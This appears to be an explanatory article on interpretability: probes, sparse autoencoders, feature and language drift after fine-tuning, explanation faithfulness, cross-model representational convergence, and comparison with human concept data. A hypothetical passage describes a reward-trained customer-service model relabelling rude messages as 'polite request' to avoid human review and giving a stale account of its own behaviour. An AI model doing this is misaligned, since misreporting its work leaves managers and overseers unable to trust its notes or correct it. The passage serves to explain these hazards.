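# Whether language models share human concepts, and how meanings drift when models are fine-tuned

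## What are concepts, representations and semantic drift in a language model?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. We have to use human words to describe what the model does internally. We might say, for example, that it represents honesty, or that it refused a request because the request looked harmful. Those words refer to human concepts, so the descriptions are accurate only if something in the model is organised enough like those concepts. Developers nearly always train a model further before releasing it, and the descriptions stay accurate only if that organisation survives the further training.

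A language model's concepts may not match human ones, and a description that was true of the model may stop being true after more training. A model can do a human task in a very different way from a person. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to do modular addition (the kind people do on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, where a person would carry digits. Semantic drift is a change, caused by training, in what a word, feature label or description refers to while its form stays the same.

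### From text to activations

A model does not work on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two working parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, in amounts that depend on the context. The feed-forward block then processes each position by itself. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole process as a running sum:

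new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in "the river bank" and "the savings bank", and attention then adds information from "river" or "savings". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

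An activation, or representation, is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given piece of text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that this vector has 4,096 numbers per token in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The numbers are easy to record but hard to interpret, because single neurons mostly respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input.

### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

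Researchers therefore look for directions instead of single numbers. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to respond to one kind of content. Its strength in a given activation is how far the activation extends in that direction. The classic example comes from Word2Vec, an older system of word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result close to "Paris", so "Madrid" minus "Spain" behaves like a direction for "capital of".

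Researchers disagree about how much calling something a feature implies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates neurons, which are parts of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. Ferrando and colleagues describe a feature as a property of the input that humans can interpret, but they also record the objection that the definition should cover properties no human would recognise. This objection matters to whether models share human concepts, because researchers who count only human-readable directions as features will find that the model's features are human-readable.

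A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher runs positive and negative sentences through the model, saves the activations at one layer, trains a classifier to separate the two groups, and tests it on new sentences. If the classifier is linear, it also yields a direction for sentiment. High accuracy may mean that the information is present in the activations, or that the probe learned the task by itself. One control is to train the same probe on random labels and compare its accuracy. Even a probe that passes this control shows only a correlation, because the activations may contain information that the model never uses. Changing the activations provides stronger evidence. When researchers subtracted a multiple of the sentiment direction from the residual stream while a model was writing, the text came out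 with the opposite sentiment.

Someone has to choose a probe's concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The reason for a large dictionary is a hypothesis called superposition: a model may represent more features than its activations have numbers, as long as only a few are active at once. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 dictionary entries for activations of 4,096 numbers, sixteen for each. Its encoder computes how active each entry is, and its decoder adds up the active entries to rebuild the original. Training minimises

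$$\|z - \mathrm{SAE}(z)\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|h(z)\|_1$$

where $z$ is the activation and $h(z)$ the list of feature strengths. The first term punishes poor reconstruction. The second punishes having too much switched on, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

The entries have no names after training, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which an entry is most active and proposes a description. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a scored version of this step. A simulator model is given only the description and predicts where the entry should be active, and the best description is the one whose predictions correlate most closely with the real activations. A description therefore summarizes how one model behaved on one collection of texts, and it does not update when the model changes.

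SAEs also lose information. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the network with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary pre-training data generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data did. So a model may have a concept even if an SAE has no feature for it.

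### Conceptual structure, and why it can be compared

Finding a direction for "bird" isn't enough to show that a model has the human concept of a bird. Psychologists also care about conceptual structure, which is how concepts relate to one another: which are similar, which belong to a category, and which are typical members of it. A robin and a penguin are both birds, but most people consider the robin a better example.

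The standard way to measure how people represent concepts is to ask them how similar two things are, for many pairs, and put the answers in a table. Multidimensional scaling then turns the table into a map on which similar things lie close together. On such a map, colours form a wheel. Musical tones form a helix, because people judge notes an octave apart to be alike even though many notes lie between them.

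A researcher can build the same table for a model by feeding in the same items, recording an activation for each, and computing the distance or angle between every pair. Suppose people put robin and sparrow at 0.9 on a similarity scale, robin and penguin at 0.5, and robin and hammer at 0.05, while the model's activations give 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The values differ but the order is the same, and a correlation over thousands of pairs measures how closely the two tables agree. This method compares only the similarities between items, so nobody has to match individual numbers in the model's activations to anything in people. A related measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, compares only each item's closest neighbours.

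Researchers can also ask the model the rating questions directly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which GPT-3's ratings of tones produced the helix and GPT-4's ratings of colours produced a pattern like the human one, although neither model had heard a sound or seen a colour. These ratings are evidence about what the models write. A model might reproduce them from what people have written about colour, so measuring activations is a separate test.

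An old objection to this method comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments break the rules that any distance must obey. For example, the distance between A and B is the same in both directions, but people's judgments can depend on which item comes first. If he was right, no arrangement of vectors compared by plain distance can reproduce human judgments perfectly, and any mismatch is partly due to the distance measure.

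### How further training works

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Fine-tuning is any further training, on new data or for a new objective, and it has two main forms.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example texts, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score often comes from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would choose. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program instead checks the final answer, for example by comparing the model's solution to a maths problem with the correct number. The program does not score the chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working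 on the problem.

A model that is chasing a reward can lose its grip on ordinary language. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, describe the danger as catastrophic forgetting of the core knowledge of language, and they counter it with a penalty on KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

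$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Take a model that can open a reply in only two ways, "Certainly" or "Unfortunately". The original model $Q$ uses each half the time, and the fine-tuned model $P$ says "Certainly" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Had the model not changed, it would be zero. (Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.511, so KL divergence isn't a true distance either.)

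Developers subtract some multiple of this number from the reward. Suppose "Certainly" earns a reward of 1 and "Unfortunately" earns 0. If developers subtract one unit of reward for each unit of divergence, the model scores best by saying "Certainly" about 73% of the time. If they subtract a tenth as much, the best share rises above 99.99%. By choosing the multiple, developers control how far the model can move. The penalty depends only on the probabilities of words, not on what the words refer to.

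### Three things that drift

A hypothetical case shows what can go wrong. A researcher trains an SAE on a model and finds a feature that activates most strongly on "Could you pass me the salt, please?" and "Would you mind closing the window?" She labels it "polite request". When she adds the feature's direction to the residual stream, the model's replies become more courteous, so the label seems to fit both the inputs that activate the feature and its effect on the output. A company then fine-tunes the model on its customer-service traffic, rewarding it for closing tickets without help from a human agent.

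In that traffic, the most courteous messages often come from people who are about to leave, such as "I would be grateful if you could close my account." After training, the same direction also responds to "Cancel it. Now.", and adding it to the residual stream makes the model offer discounts. The researcher's spreadsheet still labels the feature "polite request". This is feature drift, in which a feature comes to respond to different content, or to have different effects, after fine-tuning.

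The model also writes a short note on each ticket. It used to write "polite request" on courteous messages. Now it writes the phrase on any message it can close by itself, however rude, because that note kept tickets out of the human queue and so earned reward. In the model's output, the phrase has changed its meaning, so a manager can no longer use it to count courteous messages. Lazaridou and colleagues observed a similar change in a real system, which used "tree" for the ground when describing pictures. Language drift is the broader term for any movement of a model's text away from ordinary human usage, in grammar and vocabulary as well as meaning.

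Training can also make a model's explanations of its own behavior out of date. When a user asked the original model why some replies were longer than others, it answered that it wrote more for polite requests. This was true, since rewording a curt message politely did lengthen the reply. After the training, length depends on whether the customer seems likely to leave, but the model still gives the same answer. That answer is a stale explanation, meaning one that was true of an earlier version of the model but is false of the current one.

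These three kinds of drift can occur separately, so a check for one can miss another. A common way to look for feature drift is to freeze an SAE trained on the original model and apply it to the activations of both versions. *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines a feature's drift this way, as the change from its value in the base model on the same text. A changed value doesn't prove that the feature's label is wrong, because the feature may just respond more strongly to the same requests. The label isn't necessarily right if the value stays the same, either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) works through an idealised case in which training alters only the final step, from features to token scores, so the outputs change while the features don't. In such a model, "polite request" would still respond to polite requests and the frozen SAE would show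 no change, but the feature could have acquired a new effect.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) use the term for systematic changes in when and how existing features activate. They propose that fine-tuning works largely by repurposing features the model already has. If they are right, old labels are a particular hazard, because a repurposed feature keeps a label that may no longer fit, whereas a new feature would have no label.

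### Faithful and plausible explanations

The old answer about polite requests would convince most people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation states what influenced the model's behaviour. In their example of the harm in confusing the two, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, since an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard.

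People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it carefully, because anyone who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though every highlight would be false. Yet *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) finds that most evaluations of models' self-explanations focus on plausibility.

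*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that systems that translate activations into sentences should face tests their explanations could fail. It cites an earlier finding that some explanation methods give the same output even after the model's weights are randomised, which means that output doesn't describe what the model learned. A simple test for the customer-service model is to change only the politeness of a few hundred messages and measure the replies. The original model passes, but the fine-tuned one fails. Because the original model's result was no evidence about the fine-tuned model, the test has to be repeated after each round of training.

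We probably can't expect an explanation to pass on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because an explanation simplifies, it will always depart from what the model does on some inputs, so a single counterexample shows little. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. For example, the sentence about polite requests might still be true for billing questions but false when someone is trying to cancel.

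## Do separately trained models converge on the same internal structure?

Language models from different companies start training from different random weights, and they often differ in size and training data. If their activations organise concepts in the same way, the similarity probably isn't an accident of one training run. A description of one model's concepts might then apply to other models, and there would be some reason to hope that people organise concepts that way too. Since 2024 researchers have debated whether this convergence happens, mostly by comparing language models with models trained on images.

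### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gave the debate its current form by proposing that neural networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and captions are two kinds of shadow cast by the same world, and a model that predicts either well enough would end up modelling that world.

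To test this, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They fed the images to vision models and the captions to language models. The two kinds of activation have no coordinates in common, so they compared only neighbours. For each image they found the ten other images with the most similar activations, and for each caption the ten other captions. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

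$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $k$ is the length of each list, and $N_A(i)$ is the set of item $i$'s nearest neighbours in model A. A made-up case with five animals and one neighbour each shows how it works:

| Animal | Nearest in the image model | Nearest in the language model | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Sparrow | Sparrow | Yes |
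| Sparrow | Robin | Robin | Yes |
| Penguin | Orca | Robin | No |
| Orca | Penguin | Dolphin | No |
| Dolphin | Orca | Orca | Yes |

The image model puts the penguin next to the orca because both are black and white, while the language model puts it next to the robin because people write about both as birds. The nearest neighbour is the same in both models for three of the five animals, so the score is 0.6. With only four possible neighbours per animal, two unrelated models would already score 1/4 on average. In general the chance score is $k/(n-1)$, which is just under 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

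Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its internal representations matched those of vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the ones that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, matched language models more closely than the other vision models did, but fine-tuning it on image classification reduced the match.

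The scores reached only 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. This is about sixteen times chance, but it means fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models.

### Three possible causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. The first is that models now learn many tasks. Fewer representations can support a thousand tasks than ten, so more general models have fewer ways to differ. The second is that large models are more likely to find the best solution, while two small models may each miss it and end up with different ones. The third is that training tends to favour simple solutions, even though a large model could fit its data in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with model size.

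Something like the third reason seems necessary, because systems that behave identically can have different internals. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, gives the example of a two-state machine that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and a four-state machine that produces the same sequence. He studies transducers, abstract machines with hidden states that take in actions and put out observations. If the machines can take any form, some behaviours have implementations that don't even approximately map onto each other. But minimal linear machines, which use the fewest dimensions possible, must have nearly the same structure if they behave nearly the same way. This supports the hypothesis only if neural networks contain such machines, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found linear ones inside a modern model.

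Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for what the models converge on. Some training methods make the similarity between two items' vectors approximate their pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often the items occur together than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If beaks and feathers each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, their PMI is log(0.005/0.0001), or about 3.9. If each scene produced exactly one image and one caption, and neither lost any information, PMI values would be the same for images and text, so both kinds of model would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave a lot out. Huh and colleagues accept that this limits the argument, and found that longer captions raised the scores.

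Architecture may limit convergence as well. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what a simulated environment would look like after an action. Every predictor had the same design, but each received its images through a different frozen vision model. Predictors fed by transformers, the type of network behind language models, generally grew more alike during training, while one fed by a ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed different. The ResNet version also planned worst in four of the five environments, so poor performance may partly explain the difference.

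### How size inflates similarity scores

A rise in measured similarity is evidence of convergence only if the measure doesn't rise for other reasons. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger models score higher even if they have nothing in common.

Width, the number of values in an activation, can inflate similarity scores. It mainly affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' complete tables of pairwise similarities instead of their lists of neighbours. With many dimensions and few items, even tables built from random numbers look alike. For two independent sets of random numbers with width $d$ and $n$ items, linear CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 items, this is about 0.33 for a width of 512 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. The effect is usually smaller for real activations, which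 vary along fewer directions than random numbers do, but it still favours wide models. The neighbour score is much less affected because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ items, doesn't depend on width.

The other is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance results will usually be higher than the best of 20. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with fake models made of random numbers. Those with 128 layers got higher best scores than those with two.

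They correct both problems by shuffling. For a vision model and a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the best score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, and find the best score again, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
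4. Rescale the original score $s$ so that anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Calibration lowers the score for the five animals from 0.6 to 0. Their captions have 120 possible orders, and 22 of those give a score of 0.6 or more. The threshold is 0.8, which a score of 0.6 doesn't reach. With so few animals, three matches out of five are no evidence that the two models have anything in common.

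Gröger and colleagues then recalculated the original results for 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the calibrated scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, it hardly changed, at about 0.85. Further analysis showed that the models increasingly matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

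The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, proposed as a weaker alternative to the Platonic one, is that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning they agree on which inputs are most similar to each other. Two models with the same distances between all inputs would also have the same nearest neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse.

### What happens with more items

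Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that comparing an item's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 only tests broad categories, because ten items are about 1% of the collection. The nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car in a collection that small. With millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

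The score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the search for neighbours covered 15 million items instead of 1,024. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of this size, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall. The score between images and text held steady as the collection grew if the neighbourhood always covered 1% of the items. The image and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement of items within them.

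Koepke and colleagues also found that the original trend partly continued in newer language models when they ranked the models by how well they predicted text. When they ranked them by reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer models did not follow the trend, and their agreement with vision models levelled off. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

The evidence for convergence is much stronger among language models than between language models and image models, and comparisons among language models bear more directly on whether a description of one could apply to another. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of photographs and compared how each model ranked the similarities within a single category. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even across model families. Language models can therefore have much in common with one another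 while matching image models only roughly, and much of the doubt about convergence concerns the match between images and text.

### Shared links without shared distances

Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global structure has a different problem, which is that their measures differ in more than scale. The local measure uses only which items are neighbours, while the global ones use numerical similarities or distances. If only the local measure survives calibration, the reason could be the scale or the use of exact numbers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations.

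To cover the whole collection while ignoring the sizes of the distances, the overlap score uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every item, directly or through others, with the smallest total length. An algorithm can build the tree by starting with no links and going through all the pairs from closest to farthest, adding a link whenever it joins two groups that aren't yet connected. A tree on $n$ items always has $n-1$ links, and the overlap score is the share of these that two models' trees have in common.

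For the five animals, the image model's tree might link robin–sparrow, penguin–orca, orca–dolphin and penguin–robin. The language model's tree might link robin–sparrow, penguin–robin, orca–dolphin and penguin–dolphin. Three of the four links match, so the score is 0.75. The score expected by chance is $2/n$ for $n$ items, which is 0.4 here but only 0.002 for 1,024 items.

You et al. applied this measure to 204 pairs of models with the same kind of calibration. Every pair scored above chance, and more capable models generally had more links in common, just as they had more neighbours in common. The two measures ranked the pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968.

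They then gave less credit for a shared link if the two models disagreed about its length:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_A$ and $D_B$ are the rescaled distances in the two models, and $\tau$ is the tolerance here, not the calibration threshold. A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other keeps 91% of its credit at $\tau=1$ and 39% at $\tau=0.1$. At $\tau=0.1$, the average pair of models kept 39.2% of its neighbour score and 34.9% of its tree score. At $\tau=0.01$, it kept less than 6% of either. The advantage of more capable models also shrank at both scales. This is better evidence than the drop in scores, which must happen as the test gets stricter.

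You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and across the whole collection, but much less on the exact distances between items. The claim about distances looks stronger to me than the claim about which items are related.

 

A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This guarantees some of the close match between the two measures, and counting the links that join distant groups separately would be a sharper test. You and colleagues also used the original 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so the objection that such a small collection tests only broad categories still applies to their result.

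### Do the same features recur?

If models have neighbours in common but not distances, something must produce that pattern. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that the shared part is a list of attributes. A penguin is a bird, swims, and is black and white, whichever model is processing it. Each model gives every attribute its own direction and strength, adds up the ones that apply, and ends up with some noise as well:

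$$f(X)=A\,(Z\odot M)+\eta$$

$Z$ marks which attributes apply to the item $X$ and is the same for all models. The strengths $M$, the directions $A$ and the noise $\eta$ differ between models, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, items that share many attributes are close together in every model. The exact distances still vary because they depend on each model's $M$.

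To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained SAEs on 30 sets of activations from text, image and mixed models. The SAE features usually gave higher neighbour scores than the raw activations, especially between models trained on different kinds of data, and most of the exceptions were pairs that handled the same kind. Text models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The pattern fitted noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models.

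These results concern SAE features as a group. It is harder to tell whether a particular feature, such as "polite request", turns up in another language model, partly because SAEs themselves are unstable. *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* describes this problem, and the later *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an SAE can function well without having reproducible features.

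*SharedSAE* (2026) and *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) both aim to use a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) for several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* describes small trained adapters that translate each language model's activations into a common space, where one SAE with 32,768 features serves them all. The shared SAE kept 93.8% to 98.8% of the usefulness of SAEs trained separately for each model, with zeroed activations as the baseline.

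The same work compared the texts that most strongly activated a given feature in different models. For 590 candidate features, the median overlap (the number of texts in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.569. If each set held 100 texts, about 73 would be in both. The typical feature therefore responded to similar but not identical content, and a label written for one model would need checking before anyone used it for another. Because the adapters were part of the training, the result shows that researchers can translate between these models, but not that each model would have produced the same features by itself.

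### Agreement between models is not agreement with people

Even perfect agreement between two models wouldn't show that either one has human concepts. Two copies of the same model would have a similarity score of 1 even if both matched people poorly.

An alternative explanation is that language models from different companies train on much of the same web text and can pick up the same associations from it. For example, two models might both place "penguin" close to "Linux" because programmers often write about the operating system, whose mascot is a penguin. The models would agree, but few people sorting animals would put the two together. Bangachev and colleagues found that models tended to agree more when both had trained on more text. This finding is equally consistent with more data bringing models closer to reality and with models absorbing the same text.

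Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world itself favours certain concepts, so people and models should both arrive at them. If the agreement between models instead comes from their training text, they could share patterns that exist in writing but play little part in how people think. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason like humans, so some of the convergence may come from the researchers' choices.

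*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects another objection, a philosophical one, to the disjunction problem. A feature that responds to robins and sparrows might represent small birds, garden birds, or just "robin or sparrow". If a feature in a second model has the same neighbours, all three readings remain possible. The paper argues for looking at how a system uses its representations in particular tasks, because similarity scores can't determine what the representations are about. Researchers have to compare a model directly with people's judgments or brain activity to find out whether its "bird" is close to the human concept.

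## How closely do model representations match human judgments and brain activity?

Psychologists have long measured how people organise concepts, and researchers can use most of their tests on language models. But researchers must choose whether to ask the model for a rating, as they would ask a person, or calculate an answer from its activations. The two methods don't always agree, which probably explains some of the conflict between studies.

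### The tests

The simplest test compares a model's similarity scores for pairs of words with human ratings. For SimLex-999, a widely used set of word pairs, people rated similarity rather than association. Coffee and cup often go together but aren't alike, so the pair should score low.

In the odd-one-out task, people see three items and choose the one that belongs least. A researcher can derive a model's choice by finding the two items it represents most similarly and picking the third. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time. The task is hard because the third item changes how people see the other two. A penguin is the odd one out with a robin and a sparrow, but it belongs with the robin when the third item is a hammer.

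Category sorting tests whether a model groups items the way people do. Typicality ratings measure how good an example of its group each item is. A model that groups robins and penguins together as birds can still fail the typicality test by giving no sign that the robin is the better example.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the usual name for correlating two tables of pairwise similarities. It needs a human-to-human ceiling, since people don't fully agree with one another and nobody should expect a model to agree with them more than they do. Here is a made-up case with four items, two groups of people and one model:

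| Pair | People, group A | People, group B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin–sparrow | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Robin–penguin | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Sparrow–penguin | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Penguin–hammer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Robin–hammer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sparrow–hammer | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Spearman's correlation compares only the rankings. With $n$ pairs, no ties, and $d$ for the difference between a pair's two ranks, it is

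$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Group A ranks robin–penguin second and sparrow–penguin third, and the model swaps them. The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/210$, or 0.94. Groups A and B also differ by one swap, so their correlation is also 0.94. The model therefore agrees with group A as closely as group B does, even though its numbers for the hammer are far too high.

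### Concepts inferred from descriptions

A model's activation for an ambiguous word like "bat" may mix its meanings, here an animal and a piece of sports equipment. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having models supply the word for a description. Each prompt contained some example descriptions paired with their words, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". The activation from which the model predicted "moon" served as its representation of the concept.

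Their main model was LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta. It gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one example in its prompt and 89.5% with 24. Xu and colleagues also tried to mislead it by including an example that paired the description they were about to ask about with a random string. When that was the only example, the model copied the string. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead, so it was doing more than copying the nearest match in its prompt.

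The similarities between concepts also became more stable as the prompts included more examples, which makes them easier to compare with other data. Xu and colleagues used the similarity table from prompts with 120 examples as a reference. The table from a single example correlated with it at 0.80, and the table from 24 examples at 0.97.

They then tested these activations against human data on THINGS, a database of everyday objects, and on SimLex-999. For comparison, they used FastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, and "sense vectors", which give each meaning of a word its own vector.

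| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 (correlation with people) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Odd-one-out (same choice as people) | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Category sorting (correct category) | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

The ceiling for the odd-one-out task was 67.7%, because people often disagreed with one another. LLaMA3-70B covered a little over half the distance from chance (33.3%) to that ceiling, and the sense vectors covered almost half. The very large model's lead over this much simpler system was far bigger on SimLex-999. The odd-one-out comparison was somewhat unfair to the model, since people saw pictures of the objects and the model was given only descriptions. Its worst errors came where people had chosen by colour or texture.

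The model did better when the question was about a single feature. For example, people rate cheetahs near the top of the animals for speed but near the middle for size. Xu and colleagues calculated such ratings from the model's activations for 52 combinations of a category and a feature. The correlation with people's ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of them, with a median of 0.82. The model still matched people less closely than they matched each other, since ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at a median of 0.95. The worst result was for clothing rated by age.

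Xu and colleagues also ran the description task on 66 other models. The more a model's similarity table resembled LLaMA3-70B's, the better it tended to do on tests of language understanding and reasoning (correlation 0.83). Because the comparison was with another model, this is evidence that capable models resemble one another, as in the work on convergence. It doesn't show that resembling people makes a model more capable. All these models were base models, meaning they had not been fine-tuned.

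### Categories without typical members

The results look much worse in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, by Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025). The researchers digitised three classic studies of human categories from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. They then collected activations from more than 40 models for sentences such as "This is a robin."

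They sorted items into categories with k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups so that each item lies close to its group's average. They set the number of groups to the number of human categories and compared the two groupings by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how well an item's group in one predicts its group in the other. AMI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

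At its best layer, the average model scored about 0.55, so every kind of model had partly learned the human categories. Size made little difference in English. BERT-large, an older model that reads the words on both sides of each position, scored 0.60 with 340 million parameters, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Shani and colleagues also give an average of about 0.45 for the input layer, where each token still has its fixed starting vector. That figure calls for caution because no model in their appendix's table of input-layer scores reaches 0.30.

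The models matched human judgments of typicality less closely. For each item, Shani and colleagues measured the angle between its vector and the vector for the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". If a model represented typicality as closeness to the category, the vector for "robin" would be nearer to "bird" than the vector for "penguin" would be. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. LLaMA3-70B, which had done well on descriptions, had a correlation of about 0.15 at the input layer. At the layer that sorted categories best, its correlations on the three datasets were −0.11, 0.02 and 0.05.

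Word2Vec, the older system of word vectors, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. On the smallest dataset, CLIP's text encoder, trained on captioned images, reached 0.53 at its input layer, but it too fell below 0.2 at the layer that best separated categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that the layers that separate categories best tend to lose the structure within each category.

### Are models more efficient than people?

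Shani and colleagues explain the pattern as a difference in strategy. In their view, models compress concepts as tightly as possible, while people keep detail that looks wasteful but helps them reason flexibly. To test this, they score a grouping $C$ of $n$ items $X$ with

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta D$$

The first term is complexity, the number of bits that a group label gives about which item it refers to:

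$$I(X;C)=\log_2 n-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} n_c\log_2 n_c$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of items in group $c$. Having many small groups makes this term high. The second term is distortion, the average squared distance between an item's vector $v_i$ and the average vector $m_i$ of its group:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v_i-m_i\|^2$$

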